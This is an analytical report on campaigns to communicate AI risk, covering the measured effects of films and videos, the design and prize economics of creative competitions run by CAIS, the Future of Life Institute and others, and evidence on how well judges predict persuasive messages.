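One commenter compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Counting emails to politicians comes closer to measuring results. According to Trazzi, a video by the channel Siliconversations led to about 2,000 emails to representatives from 80,000 views, or 2.5%. That was many more than came from a collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations, a much bigger channel. Siliconversations devoted its whole video to asking viewers to write. The request probably matters more than the channel's size for generating emails, though regular viewers of a small channel may also be unusually willing to do what its presenter asks.

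### What films about other dangers achieved

Books and feature films take more time than the other formats here. Abramovitch estimates that a book takes roughly 1,000 minutes to read, so one person who finishes it spends as much time on the argument as about a hundred viewers of the *AI 2027* video. He planned to give reading more weight than watching in future estimates because it takes more effort. That is sensible, but it doesn't account for how many buyers finish the book.

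Films are credited with larger effects. Wilson credits mass movements and cultural works such as *Dr. Strangelove* with creating the pressure that led to nuclear treaties, and Trippenbach and colleagues believe that *The Day After* moved public opinion. TheLatter film's effect is hard to judge from its timing, because the movement to freeze nuclear arsenals had already drawn huge crowds in 1982, a year before the broadcast. William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans just before and just after the broadcast for *Before and After The Day After* (1986), and found little change in their opinions on nuclear policy, despite the film's vast audience. The film may still have kept people talking or influenced politicians who saw it.

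The evidence for *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary on climate change, is better. Jessica Nolan (2010) found that people who watched it knew more about the causes of global warming, worried more and were more willing to cut their emissions. In her study of students, this willingness did not necessarily lead to action.

*The Al Gore Effect* (Jacobsen, 2011) compares purchases of carbon offsets in American postcode areas within ten miles of a cinema showing *An Inconvenient Truth* with purchases in areas further away. In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose by 50% more in the nearby areas. The comparison with distant areas makes this stronger evidence than a survey of people leaving the cinema. However, there was little sign that the new buyers bought offsets again a year later.

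Documentaries about animal welfare also suggest caution about film. In a comment on 80,000 Hours' results, someone from a charity that evaluates work for animals wrote that many such films exist, and some funders want more, without clear evidence that they help animals cost-effectively.

People who make a film about AI should therefore plan for a short burst of interest. Viewers could buy a carbon offset in a few minutes on the evening they saw the film. AI has no equivalent purchase, so the film-makers would need a specific request ready on the day of release.

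## Setting up a prize competition

The very different audiences for 80,000 Hours' first two videos suggest that even experienced producers can't reliably predict which work will succeed. An organisation may therefore prefer to run a prize competition. It publishes a brief describing the work it wants, many people make that work at their own expense, and the organisation pays only those who do well.

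### When to offer a prize

The main alternatives to a prize are a commission, in which an organisation pays a chosen person for a specified work, and a grant, which pays someone in advance to carry out their own plan. Both require the organisation to pick the right person beforehand. A prize is more useful when the organisation can't say who will do well or what good work would look like. Few organisations would have thought to commission Suzy Shepherd's *Writing Doom*, a drama about television writers who have to make a superintelligent AI the villain of their show's next season, but it won the top prize in a 2024 competition.

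That competition, the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), drew more than 180 entries, and six winners shared $70,000. If each entry took 40 hours, the entrants worked at least 7,200 hours in total and the institute paid less than $10 an hour. More than 170 entries earned nothing, and this unpaid work is part of the reason a prize looks cheap to the organiser.

Prizes are a poor way to get expensive work. The first 80,000 Hours video cost about $160,000, and few people would spend that much for a chance of winning $10,000. A winning entry also may not come with an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million. An organisation that already knows a good presenter with the right audience should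 probably commission that person instead.

Organisers can also combine a prize with a commission. In 2026 Google, the prize foundation XPRIZE and Range Media Partners ran the Future Vision XPRIZE for films about hopeful futures. Entrants sent trailers and written outlines, so they could find out whether anyone wanted their film before making it. According to *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), the organisers chose from more than 2,500 entries and gave the winner $100,000 and $2.5 million towards a full-length version. The film is about a boy who recreates his late mother's voice, so it doesn't show how to explain catastrophic risk, but the two-stage format would suit an explainer competition. An organiser could ask for an outline and the first two minutes of a video, then pay a few finalists to complete theirs.

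### The main competitions

CAIS and the Future of Life Institute have each run several competitions for work about advanced AI.

| Competition | Organiser | Entry period | What entrants had to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldbuilding contest | Future of Life Institute | 1 January–15 April 2022 | A detailed, hopeful picture of 2045 |
| AI Safety Arguments Competition | CAIS | Until 27 May 2022 | Short paragraphs or one-line arguments |
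| Explainer bounty | CAIS | 4 August–31 December 2022 | Explainers for people new to the subject |
| Superintelligence Imagined | Future of Life Institute | 31 May–31 August 2024 | Work in any medium about superintelligence and its dangers |
| Keep the Future Human | Future of Life Institute | 1–30 November 2025 | Digital work based on an essay by the institute's executive director |
| The Soundtrack of Safety | CAIS and HiiiWAV, an Oakland arts and technology incubator | Announced 17 September 2026, final on 3 October | Songs about life with AI |

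### Choosing the audience and writing the brief

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) aimed its arguments competition at policymakers, technology executives and machine-learning researchers. For the bounty, it wanted explainers that people could understand without having read a book or technical paper on AI safety, or either of two specialist forums. That description of the audience is much more useful than "the general public" because an entrant can find someone who has read none of these and test a draft on them.

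Some prize competitions are meant to inform the organiser. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, held a contest in 2022 and 2023 for new considerations that could change its own views. Even an excellent explainer of familiar ideas would not have served that purpose. *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports that six entries shared $225,000. These prizes are hard to compare with those in the CAIS bounty, which had a different purpose and excluded original research.

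A competition brief can end up rewarding slogans. In the arguments competition, CAIS accepted paragraphs of any length and "one-liners" of up to 25 words. It received more than 800 submissions, many taken from existing work. A one-liner can be memorable, but it has no room for the steps of an argument or the conditions on a claim. One entrant wrote that most AI experts think advanced AI is much more likely than climate change to wipe out human life. When another reader doubted this, the entrant traced it to a journalist's article, which linked to a paper that didn't seem to support the word "most".

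CAIS forbade misleading arguments, and its staff checked the facts in the entries it released. It also wanted a collection of points for other writers to develop, and short entries suit that purpose. But short entries would be a poor result for an organiser who wanted lay readers to understand loss of control, so the later bounty asked for work that combined several sources into one coherent piece.

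The brief for the worldbuilding contest had the opposite problem, because it specified too much of the answer. Entrants had to describe a world in which artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people across most tasks) had existed for at least five years without a major war and with the great powers still in balance. The Future of Life Institute wanted people to work out how humanity might reach such a future. Several commenters on its announcement thought no plausible story could follow the rules, because AI that advanced would already have upset the balance of power.

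One critic compared the contest to asking for optimistic stories about COVID in January 2020. Writers would have made the virus less deadly and masks more effective, the critic argued, and governments that planned around those stories would have made bad policy. One of the organisers replied that very rapid progress wasn't guaranteed and that they had deliberately kept much of the world familiar. That reply is reasonable for people who expect slow change, but the criticism applies to any brief that requires a happy ending, because the easiest way to write one is to assume the problem away.

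A competition with a very broad brief may attract good work that isn't about catastrophic risk. For their 2026 song contest, the Center for AI Safety and HiiiWAV invited songs about anything from falling for a chatbot to watching a machine learn one's job. The winning song was about what people lose when machines take over art, and the second was about giving more and more of one's life to AI. Only the third-placed song was about what happens when people build something they can't control.

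Superintelligence Imagined had the clearest brief of these. Every entry had to help its audience answer the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" Answering "how" requires a mechanism, so a frightening image alone wouldn't be enough. The question is worded on the assumption that the threat is real, but the institute partly made up for this by suggesting some counterarguments for entrants to address.

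Keep The Future Human's *Creative Contest* was closer to a campaign. It told entrants to set aside two or three hours to read the essay it was based on, which argues against building human-level AI, and to help spread the essay's ideas and motivate action. Suggested entries ranged from an animated explainer to a proposal for a political party's platform. Basing every entry on one text gives newcomers something to work from and makes factual errors easier to catch, but it also gives them little reason to explore where the text might be wrong.

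### Formats and length

Superintelligence Imagined accepted any medium that entrants could put online, so its winners included work that an essay contest would have excluded. Besides *Writing Doom*, the winners were a set of magazine covers from the future, an interview with Yoshua Bengio, a video with LEGO animation, a multimedia story about a president's mysterious plan and a graphic novel with a classroom discussion guide.

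Requiring several formats, rather than just allowing them, can deter entrants. The worldbuilding contest required each team to submit a timeline from 2022 to 2045, two short stories, answers to fourteen questions and an original piece of art, music or video. Confident writers commented that the last requirement put them off. One planned to type prompts into an image generator until it produced something acceptable. Another suggested having a single illustrator work on the best entries afterwards, which would have kept the pictures without excluding the writers.

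Requiring every entrant to produce four kinds of work may have encouraged people to work together. The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* attracted 352 people in 144 teams, or about 2.4 people per team. But an organiser can encourage teams without this requirement.

Entries need a length limit, announced at the start so that people don't spend time making more than is needed. Superintelligence Imagined had no limit, and the judges found some of the films too long. One judge struggled to stay engaged through an animated introduction lasting an hour and twenty minutes, and another thought a film of over 34 minutes could have been 10 to 15. Both films received honourable mentions but no money. For Keep the Future Human, the institute set a maximum of 20 minutes, or about 3,500 words.

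### How large the purse should be

The purse is the total prize money. Dividing it by the number of entries gives the average entrant's expected winnings, and dividing it by the number of winners gives the average prize. For comparison, the table includes two film competitions that weren't about AI risk. One is the Future Vision XPRIZE, whose four runners-up received $100,000 each, according to *Filmi i shkurtër i prodhuar me AI «The Gifted» fiton garën inauguruese*, an Albanian report. The report also says that *The Gifted* won another $50,000 in a public vote. Higgsfield, which sells AI tools for making videos, describes the other competition in a press release, *The Largest AI Film Competition Highlights Emerging Trends in Global AI Filmmaking* (2026).

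| Competition | Purse | Entries | Paid winners | Average per entry | Average per winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Arguments Competition | $20,000 | Over 800 | About 80 | $25 | $250 |
| Explainer bounty | Up to $20,000 | – | Up to 10 | – | $2,000 |
| Worldbuilding contest | Up to $70,000 | 144 | Up to 23 | $486 | $3,043 |
| Keep the Future Human | Up to $112,500 | – | Up to 20 | – | $5,625 |
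| The Soundtrack of Safety | $24,000 | – | 3 | – | $8,000 |
| Superintelligence Imagined | $70,000 | Over 180 | 6 | $389 | $11,667 |
| AI Worldviews Contest | $225,000 | – | 6 | – | $37,500 |
| Higgsfield | $500,000 | Nearly 8,800 | 23 | $57 | $21,739 |
| Future Vision XPRIZE (cash only) | $550,000 | Over 2,500 | 5 | $220 | $110,000 |

These averages are a poor guide to how well entrants were paid for their time. If a one-liner took ten minutes to write, $25 works out to $150 an hour, while $389 for a film that took 100 hours is less than $4 an hour. Both times are guesses, but they would have to be very wrong for films to have paid more per hour.

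Money probably wasn't the main reason people made films for Superintelligence Imagined. Some may have wanted an audience or a reason to finish a project. The maker of the Bengio interview wrote that Bengio would probably not have taken part without the competition. An organiser with little prize money can therefore offer other things that entrants value, such as introductions to experts or comments on a draft.

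The advertised prize total should match the prizes on offer, because entrants need the true figure to decide whether to spend a month on a film. The Future of Life Institute advertised "$100,000+" in prizes for the worldbuilding contest, but the prizes listed in the same announcement add up to at most $70,000, including $10,000 that the judges could choose not to award. CAIS advertised $25,000 for the song contest and announced three prizes totaling $24,000, a gap small enough to do little harm.

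The organiser should also have the money before announcing the competition. The FTX Future Fund, which first funded the explainer bounty, collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022, when the bounty still had weeks to run. CAIS found other funding and continued to award prizes. If it hadn't, people who had already done the work might have received nothing.

### One large prize or several

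The economists Benny Moldovanu and Aner Sela studied how to divide a purse in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (2001). In their model, everyone pays for their own effort and the best entries win the prizes in order. With two prizes, an entrant's expected gain is:

expected gain = p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ − c × g(x)

V₁ and V₂ are the two prizes, and p₁ and p₂ are the entrant's chances of winning them. x is the entrant's effort, g(x) describes how the cost grows with effort, and c is lower for more able entrants. Each entrant knows their own ability but not their rivals'.

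Suppose an organiser has $50,000 and can offer one prize or two of $25,000. Another 100 hours of work would raise a strong film-maker's chance of coming first from 30% to 40%. Her chance of coming second would fall from 30% to 25%, because she would sometimes move up from second to first. The same extra work would raise a less able entrant's chance of coming first from 1% to 2% and of coming second from 4% to 9%.

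| | Extra expected winnings with one $50,000 prize | Extra expected winnings with two $25,000 prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong film-maker | $5,000 | $1,250 |
| Less able entrant | $500 | $1,500 |

Splitting the prize money among several winners gives weaker entrants more reason to work and stronger entrants less. Moldovanu and Sela showed that which effect is larger depends on whether each extra hour of work is harder than the last. If it is equally hard or easier, a single prize produces the most total effort, however ability is distributed. If it is harder, several prizes may produce more. For example, a film-maker who already works every evening would need a large reward to give up her weekends too, while someone who has barely started can easily add a few hours.

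Most entrants to these competitions have jobs or studies, so each extra hour is probably harder for them to spare than the last, which favours offering several prizes. However, the model measures total effort, including effort on entries nobody will use. An organiser who wants one outstanding film should care most about the strongest entrants, who work less hard when the prize money is split.

The model also assumes that the number of entrants is fixed, that the best work always wins and that people care only about the money. In practice, judges' tastes affect who wins, and a freelancer who can't afford to risk three months' work going unpaid may enter only if there are several prizes. The theory is therefore more useful for spotting bad incentives than for calculating the right way to split the prize money.

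Superintelligence Imagined originally had five equal prizes of $10,000, so an entrant who felt sure of a place in the top five had no financial reason to improve the work further. The judges admired *Writing Doom* so much that the institute added a $20,000 grand prize for it. The extra prize couldn't have motivated entrants, because they didn't know about it when they made their work. The film's quality is further evidence that the best entrants had motives other than prize money.

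For Keep the Future Human, the institute announced five prizes of $10,000 and ten of $5,000 in advance. It also offered up to five special prizes of $2,500 for the best work in a category, such as entries by people under 21. But the judges would choose the categories only when they saw the entries, so nobody could aim for one with confidence. If an organiser wants one explainer for teenagers and another for church groups, a better plan is to announce a separate first prize for each. Entrants then still have a strong reason to try to come first, and the organiser gets work for both audiences.

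Many small prizes make sense for a competition that collects arguments, because the organiser wants many usable entries and the hundredth may add something the first lacks.

### Eligibility and existing work

The Future of Life Institute let people of any age and from any country enter both Superintelligence Imagined and Keep the Future Human, provided that there was an English version of their entry. People could submit several entries but win only one prize. Under the Keep the Future Human rules, winners under 18 needed an adult to receive the money for them. CAIS avoided this complication in its bounty by accepting only adults, but that also excluded teenagers who might have known how to explain AI to others their age.

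Organisers also have to decide whether to accept existing work. The institute excluded anything already published. In the arguments competition, CAIS let people submit other writers' words if they named the source, and said that it might reward both the original author and the person who found the passage. In the bounty, it offered nominal prizes to people who pointed out good public material that it didn't know about.

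It is sensible to spend a small part of the prize money on rewarding people who find existing work. This is cheap, and publicizing a good explainer that few people have seen may be more useful than producing a competing one. The risk is that entrants mostly submit quotations that specialists already know. Limiting these rewards to a separate prize would protect the money for new work.

### AI tools

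AI tools make it easier to enter a film competition. According to Higgsfield, the brothers who won third prize in its competition made their film in five days. The company received almost fifty times as many entries as Superintelligence Imagined, for a prize fund about seven times as large. Higgsfield presents this as a success, and the number of entries is good publicity for its product. An explainer competition with eight judges and no product to promote would struggle badly to judge 8,800 films.

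The Future of Life Institute has allowed entrants to use AI as long as they say how. For Superintelligence Imagined, it required them to disclose how and where AI-generated material appeared. For Keep the Future Human, it asked them to rate their AI use from 0 ("not even spellcheck") to 10 (made entirely by AI) and describe it in one sentence. The description is more informative than the rating, because a 5 could mean that a person wrote the script and AI made the pictures, or the reverse. A factual error is much more likely when AI wrote the script.

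Organisers of explainer competitions should require entrants to list a source for each factual claim, so that they have to check the script, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The team behind the winning magazine covers included citations with each cover, so this requirement needn't spoil a creative format.

Organisers have little reason to ban AI from an animated explainer whose maker could never afford a studio. A ban makes more sense for a song contest about what people lose to machines, since entrants and listeners may feel cheated if a machine wrote the song. Organisers should state in the brief whether AI is allowed, so that they don't have to settle it in a dispute over the winner.

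### Rights to reuse the work

A competition is of little use if the organiser can't show people the results. These competitions handled rights in three ways:

- In the arguments competition, anyone who accepted a prize agreed to put the entry in the public domain, so that anyone could use or change it.
- In the explainer bounty, winners gave CAIS a non-exclusive, royalty-free licence to reprint their work. CAIS had to credit the author but didn't have to link to the original.
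- In Superintelligence Imagined, entrants kept their intellectual property and gave the institute a worldwide, irrevocable and royalty-free licence to host and distribute the work.

Requiring entrants to put their work in the public domain suits one-line arguments, which other writers will want to shorten or combine. It works badly for borrowed arguments, because someone who submits a sentence by Nick Bostrom can't give up Bostrom's rights in it. Film-makers and novelists would probably refuse the requirement, since they may hope to sell a longer version of their entry.

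A non-exclusive licence is a better default, but it should cover the uses the organiser is likely to need. A licence to "host and distribute" a film doesn't clearly cover translating it, adding subtitles or cutting it into clips. One judge suggested turning two of the videos into series of shorter ones, which would need the makers' permission unless the rules already allowed it. The organiser can ask for the right to translate and shorten the work, and let the maker approve the final version so that nobody cuts out an important qualification.

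The institute also required free access to the entries on its website, but suggested that people who wanted to sell a game or a book could submit a free demonstration version.

### Deadlines and publication dates

Good films take time. Entrants had three months for Superintelligence Imagined and nearly as long from launch to deadline for Keep the Future Human. The song contest took only sixteen days from announcement to final. That may be enough for a song, but it favours people who can start immediately or already have something suitable. CAIS and HiiiWAV called the contest global, yet at least two of the three winning songs came from California, where the finalists' songs were performed live.

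In both recent Future of Life Institute competitions, entrants had to keep their work unpublished until about the time of the results. Publishing everything together gives journalists a single event to cover. For Keep the Future Human, winners had to release their work in the 48 hours before the announcement, so visitors could see it as soon as the news came out.

The delay also has drawbacks. Superintelligence Imagined closed on 31 August 2024 and the institute announced the winners on 25 October, so finished work went unseen for eight weeks. A claim about what AI can't do might become false in that time. For its bounty, CAIS instead considered work that people had already published during the contest. Readers could point out mistakes before CAIS awarded a prize, and CAIS could pay each winner without waiting for the deadline. Early publication seems better for written explainers, which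 are easy to correct, but a film may benefit more from a coordinated release.

### Finding entrants outside the field

People who already worry about AI are the easiest entrants to reach, because they read the forums where organisers announce competitions. People entered the arguments competition by commenting on a forum post, so those new to the topic first had to find a website written for people who already knew it. This probably helps explain why the entries included many familiar quotations.

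Experts did well in the worldbuilding contest. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) reports that a second prize went to researchers from two British centres, one studying existential risk and the other the future of intelligence. Namgyal and Hanschke, both doctoral students in AI, were on a five-person team that won third place. These teams may have deserved to win, and expert knowledge was useful for answering the contest's fourteen questions. But one of the Future of Life Institute's stated aims was to find collaborators outside its existing network, and awarding prizes to researchers in the same field does little to achieve that.

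Superintelligence Imagined seems to have reached a wider range of people. In its launch post, the Future of Life Institute (2024) asked for teams with a diverse set of skills, and FAD Magazine, an art magazine, publicised the contest. The winners included a film-maker, a group that listed a marketing specialist and two interns, and a youth-led studio that makes science videos for young Asians. Letting entrants choose their format probably helped as much as the publicity, since a graphic illustrator has little reason to enter an essay contest.

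For Keep the Future Human, the institute offered a $30 gift voucher to anyone who referred a new entrant, as long as the entry was sincere. At that rate, 200 extra entries would cost $6,000. But people mostly refer their friends. *A song for a better future with AI* describes how one entry, which received an honourable mention, was made. Its lyricist had written about AI risk before, the singer led the German chapter of Effective Altruism (a movement closely connected with work on AI risk), and his son, a professional video producer, made the video. Two of the makers already belonged to circles that discuss AI risk, although the project also brought in a musician and a video producer.

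A better method is to work with an organisation that entrants already trust, as CAIS did with HiiiWAV. Teachers' associations, film schools and local radio stations could do the same. The organiser should also measure whether this worked. Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Rules* provided for optional questions about entrants' jobs and education. Also asking whether they had made anything about AI before would show how many were new to the subject.

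### Plans for the winners

*Writing Doom* had about 507,000 views within a year of winning, which suggests that a prize can lead to a large audience, but most organisers can't count on a winner like that. After Superintelligence Imagined, the Future of Life Institute put the winning works on its website indefinitely. It also planned to feature one winner in each edition of a newsletter with more than 43,000 subscribers, according to its *Illustrating Superintelligence* (2024). This exposure is useful, but people who subscribe to a newsletter about the dangers of technology are probably not the newcomers the contest was for.

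The institute considered working with screenwriters and film-makers to turn its worldbuilding winners' imagined futures into fiction, or placing the stories in major publications. The organisers were still debating how to reach a wider audience when they announced the contest. The winners' worlds later featured in a podcast series, which is a much smaller result than a television drama.

By 2025 the institute was encouraging entrants to submit an optional distribution plan, and suggested that it cover the intended audience and the channel that would publish the work. Prize-winners with especially strong plans could receive a grant of $500 or more. Writing the plan is valuable because it makes entrants think about the audience before they finish the work. But $500 won't buy much promotion. Abramovitch and Chen estimate that paid promotion on YouTube buys about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar,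 so $500 would buy about 4,000 minutes, enough for about 400 people to watch a ten-minute video to the end. An organiser with $100,000 could offer one fewer $10,000 prize and spend that money on promotion instead, which would be twenty times the $500 grant.

Partners with their own audiences may help more than advertising. On the day of the song contest's final, a separate campaign supported by CAIS brought together creators with more than 300 million combined subscribers to ask for a global slowdown in AI development. An organiser with such contacts could arrange for two or three creators to present the winning explainers and announce this in the competition brief. This would attract better entrants and solve much of the distribution problem.

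Promising work may also need editing. In *Express interest for our upcoming fiction competition*, the Center for AI Safety says it is considering up to $25,000 in prizes, help with editing, and publication on AI Frontiers, a platform it created. Good stories with weak endings are common in competitions, and a few days of an editor's time may improve one more than a larger prize would.

Collections of short arguments need to be tested and ranked. CAIS had planned to test the arguments with each of its three audiences. It released about 80 of them in random order, and when a reader asked for the best ones to be ranked by effectiveness, CAIS replied that it didn't have enough data to do this accurately. A writer who wanted to persuade a senator therefore had to guess which arguments would work.

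Organisers should also publish the results. While the bounty was still open, CAIS said it had awarded several prizes and would give details in January 2023. A reader later asked in the same discussion whether the results were out, and nobody answered. A short account of the number of entries, the winners and how many people had seen each work a year later would take an afternoon to write and would help the next organiser decide whether to run a competition.

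## Judging the entries

A competition's judges decide which entries get the money and the publicity. They can usually spot an explainer that is confusing or wrong, but it is much less certain that they can tell which of two good explainers would change more people's minds.

A workable judging procedure has six steps:

1. Check that each entry is eligible, for example that it is on the subject and within the length limit.
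2. Have two people look briefly at every eligible entry and remove those with no chance of winning.
3. Have at least three judges score each remaining entry on written criteria, without knowing who made it.
4. Bring the judges together to discuss the entries on which their scores differ most.
5. Have a specialist check the factual claims in the finalists, and let entrants correct small errors.
6. Have every judge see the finalists and vote.

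The judges should score the entries alone before discussing them, because one confident judge can sway the rest. The accuracy check comes late because it is slow, but it has to come before the vote, while the judges can still drop an entry.

The rules of FQxI's *How Quantum is Life?* (2025), a science essay competition, are a good model for most of these steps. Entrants had to write for educated non-specialists. Staff checked each essay and gave its author a random name to use until the results. Expert readers, members of the institute and the other entrants then scored essays from 1 to 10 and wrote a short reason for each score. The thirty highest-rated essays became finalists, and the expert judges could add as many as fifteen others. Those judges then met to choose the winners.

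FQxI also required entrants to score three rival essays to be eligible as finalists. This spreads the work at little cost, but entrants gain by marking their rivals down, so the organisers reserved the right to discard suspicious ratings. Peer scoring would suit an explainer competition less well, because people who have spent three months making a film about AI can't judge what a newcomer would find confusing.

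Organisers can easily hide names from judges when the entries are essays, but often can't when they are films. One judge in the Superintelligence Imagined contest wrote that Yoshua Bengio's appearance made an interview more credible. She could fairly count this in its favour, since viewers will see him too. But judges don't need to know the name of a famous writer or producer who never appears on screen.

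### How long judging takes

Suppose nine judges have 180 entries, each entry needs three readings, and a reading takes 20 minutes. The total is 180 × 3 × 20 minutes, or 180 hours, which is 20 hours per judge. A 20-minute film would take longer, since the judge also has to write comments.

A quick first sift halves the work. If two people each spend five minutes on every entry, the sift takes 30 hours of their combined time. If they keep 60 entries, three full reviews of each take another 60 hours, for a total of 90. They should keep any entry that either of them likes, because a good film may start slowly.

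According to the Center for AI Safety's *$20k in bounties for AI safety public materials*, 29 volunteers sifted the 800 or more entries to its arguments competition before staff reviewed the best of them. If three volunteers had read each entry, each volunteer would have read about 83, which is manageable for single sentences and paragraphs but not for films.

When entries are divided among the judges, an entry could lose simply because it went to three strict ones. A 7 is a high score from a judge whose scores average 5, but a low one from a judge whose scores average 8. The organiser can correct for this by subtracting each judge's average from their scores before comparing entries. Having all the judges see every finalist removes most of the remaining unfairness.

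### Published criteria and panels

The Future of Life Institute published three criteria for each of its two recent competitions. Portability in the table means how easily an entry can spread to other places and formats without losing its effect.

| | Superintelligence Imagined (2024) | Keep the Future Human (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main message | Conveys the risks of superintelligence effectively to its intended audience | Engages with the essay's ideas and serves the contest's aims, including motivating action |
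| Accuracy | Scientifically accurate and plausible | No separate criterion |
| Craft | No separate criterion | Quality of the creative work |
| Reach | Accessibility and portability | Accessibility and portability, including the distribution plan |
| Judges | Nine named people, one of them from the institute | Anthony Aguirre, who wrote the essay, and colleagues at the institute |

For Superintelligence Imagined, the Future of Life Institute didn't assign numerical weights to the judging criteria, but it told entrants that conveying the risk mattered most and that an entry that did this poorly was very unlikely to win. It also suggested, but didn't require, testing a prototype on the intended audience.

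The nine judges knew a lot about communication. One had run the media strategy for Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower, and others came from brand strategy, the arts, AI ethics and compliance at Google. None of their published biographies describes technical AI research as the judge's main job, which is a weakness in a panel that has to judge scientific accuracy. The panel also didn't include the kind of newcomer described in the brief, since all nine already worked on technology or wrote about it.

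The judges' comments suggest that written criteria don't fully determine what judges reward. Justin Liang, the judge from Google, wrote that he had given a short story and a video game high marks for creativity, which wasn't one of the three criteria. Alexis Harrell excused some sensationalism in a graphic novel because readers expect it from comics. Regular comic readers may expect it, but the makers intended this book for classrooms, where students may take its predictions more seriously.

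Other comments were guesses about how the public would behave. Beatrice Erkers liked a nine-minute video but doubted that anyone would watch all of it. The organiser could have tested this by showing the video to twenty people.

The contest run by Keep The Future Human had no accuracy criterion, so an entry could represent Aguirre's essay faithfully and repeat any mistake in it without losing marks. Aguirre was probably the best person to notice an entry that misrepresented his argument, but he was poorly placed to notice a flaw in the argument or a step that a newcomer couldn't follow. Three more judges, one a critic of the essay and two who had never read it, would have covered both gaps.

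### How the weights change the winner

When judges score several criteria, the organiser has to combine the scores. The usual method is a weighted average:

total = (clarity weight × clarity) + (accuracy weight × accuracy) + (reach weight × reach)

The weights add up to 1. The three entries below are invented, and each has scores out of 10.

| Entry | Clarity | Accuracy | Reach | Total with equal weights | Total if accuracy counts for half | Total if reach counts for half |
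|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay with full references | 7 | 9 | 3 | 6.3 | **7.2** | 5.4 |
| Animated video | 9 | 6 | 6 | **7.0** | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| One-minute clip | 6 | 4 | 10 | 6.7 | 5.8 | **7.6** |

In the last two columns, clarity counts for 0.3 and the remaining criterion for 0.2. Each entry wins under one set of weights, even though the judges' scores stay the same. An organiser who publishes criteria without weights leaves much of the decision open, and each judge may use different weights without saying so.

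Averaging also lets popularity make up for errors. The clip wins in the last column with an accuracy score of 4, and the prize would help spread its mistakes. Requiring every winner to score at least 6 for accuracy would rule out the clip, however many people would watch it. The judges could then choose between the other two on clarity and reach.

A minimum works only if judges agree on what counts as an error. For its explainer bounty, the Center for AI Safety said that it didn't expect to agree with every claim in a winning entry, but would refuse work it believed to be false or misleading. A judge who thinks advanced AI is fifty years away should mark down an entry for saying that all experts expect it in ten years, but not for giving ten years as its own forecast.

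Judges need to check every figure. One entry in the arguments competition gave experts' average estimate of the chance of extinction as "10-20% (?)", with the question mark in the original.

### Judging by whether the judges changed their minds

Open Philanthropy used a very different standard in its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest, where its employees judged essays by how much they informed the judges' own thinking. Entrants had to address either the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2043, or the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. The contest divided $225,000 among six essays.

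Under the rules of the *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, considerations that changed a judge's beliefs counted for 67% of the judging and clearer concepts for 33%. An essay could win by moving a judge's estimate in either direction, by making the judge more or less certain of it, or by showing which question needed more research. The panel published the range of its members' initial estimates, which ran from about 10% to 45% on the contest's first question and about 5% to 50% on the second. It kept the judges' names secret so that entrants could not tailor essays to one judge's opinions.

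A screening panel graded the entries blind to remove any that weren't serious. The judges then chose at least 24 finalists and picked the winners from those. Open Philanthropy promised blind grading only for the screening, and it encouraged entrants to post their essays on public forums, where a judge could easily have seen an author's name.

The winners show that a panel worried about AI can reward arguments against its own view. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winning essays from 135 entries, and at least four of their titles suggest a smaller or more distant danger. One of the two first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets are not pricing in transformative AI within thirty years. Schukraft writes that the judges sometimes liked an essay because it argued clearly for something they thought was wrong,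 and that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners.

This standard suits experts because the judges are also the audience. They can report whether an essay changed their own minds instead of predicting how strangers will react. They also know the subject well enough to notice when an argument is clever but unsound.

The same standard would not work for lay explainers. Even the clearest possible account of why an AI system might resist being switched off would get almost none of the 67%, because it wouldn't change the mind of someone who has known the argument for years. A technical essay on combining uncertain estimates might get most of it, even if newcomers gave up on the first page.

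It is better to have lay readers judge clarity and specialists judge accuracy than to replace the experts with lay judges, which would solve only part of the problem. Lay judges could say whether an explainer had changed their minds, but many couldn't tell whether it had given them a good reason to.

### Whether a panel can pick what persuades

Organisers who want the winner to persuade people usually ask judges which entry they think would be most persuasive. Experiments on other topics suggest that people are bad at predicting this.

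In 2018, Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, reviewed 151 comparisons between pairs of messages to see whether the message people rated as more persuasive actually persuaded more. It did in 58% of cases, which was not significantly better than guessing. Such ratings usually come from the target audience rather than a prize jury, so the review doesn't directly measure how well judges predict persuasiveness.

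*The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. Defenders of such ratings cite this finding, but the correlation compares people rather than messages, so a judge can't use it to determine which message works better, as the earlier example of messages A and B showed.

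Professionals don't seem to do much better. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) asked people who write political messages for a living, and members of the public, to predict which messages would work. The study used 172 written messages, according to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*. Both groups did barely better than chance, and the professionals did no better than the public.

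Results in advertising are similar. In *Predictive validity of evidence-based persuasion principles*, experts picked the more effective of two advertisements 55% of the time, and consumer tests identified it 59% of the time. Scoring each advertisement against a checklist of persuasion principles identified it 75% of the time. However, the study measured effectiveness by whether people remembered the advertisement the next day, and a person can remember a frightening film about AI without believing it. The checklist result is still a reason to have judges score specific features of an entry instead of giving one overall impression.

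The advertising study also found that combining several people's predictions made them considerably more accurate. The gain is modest if each judge is only slightly better than chance. If nine judges each had a 55% chance of being right and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right 62% of the time. Judges with similar jobs and tastes tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the figure.

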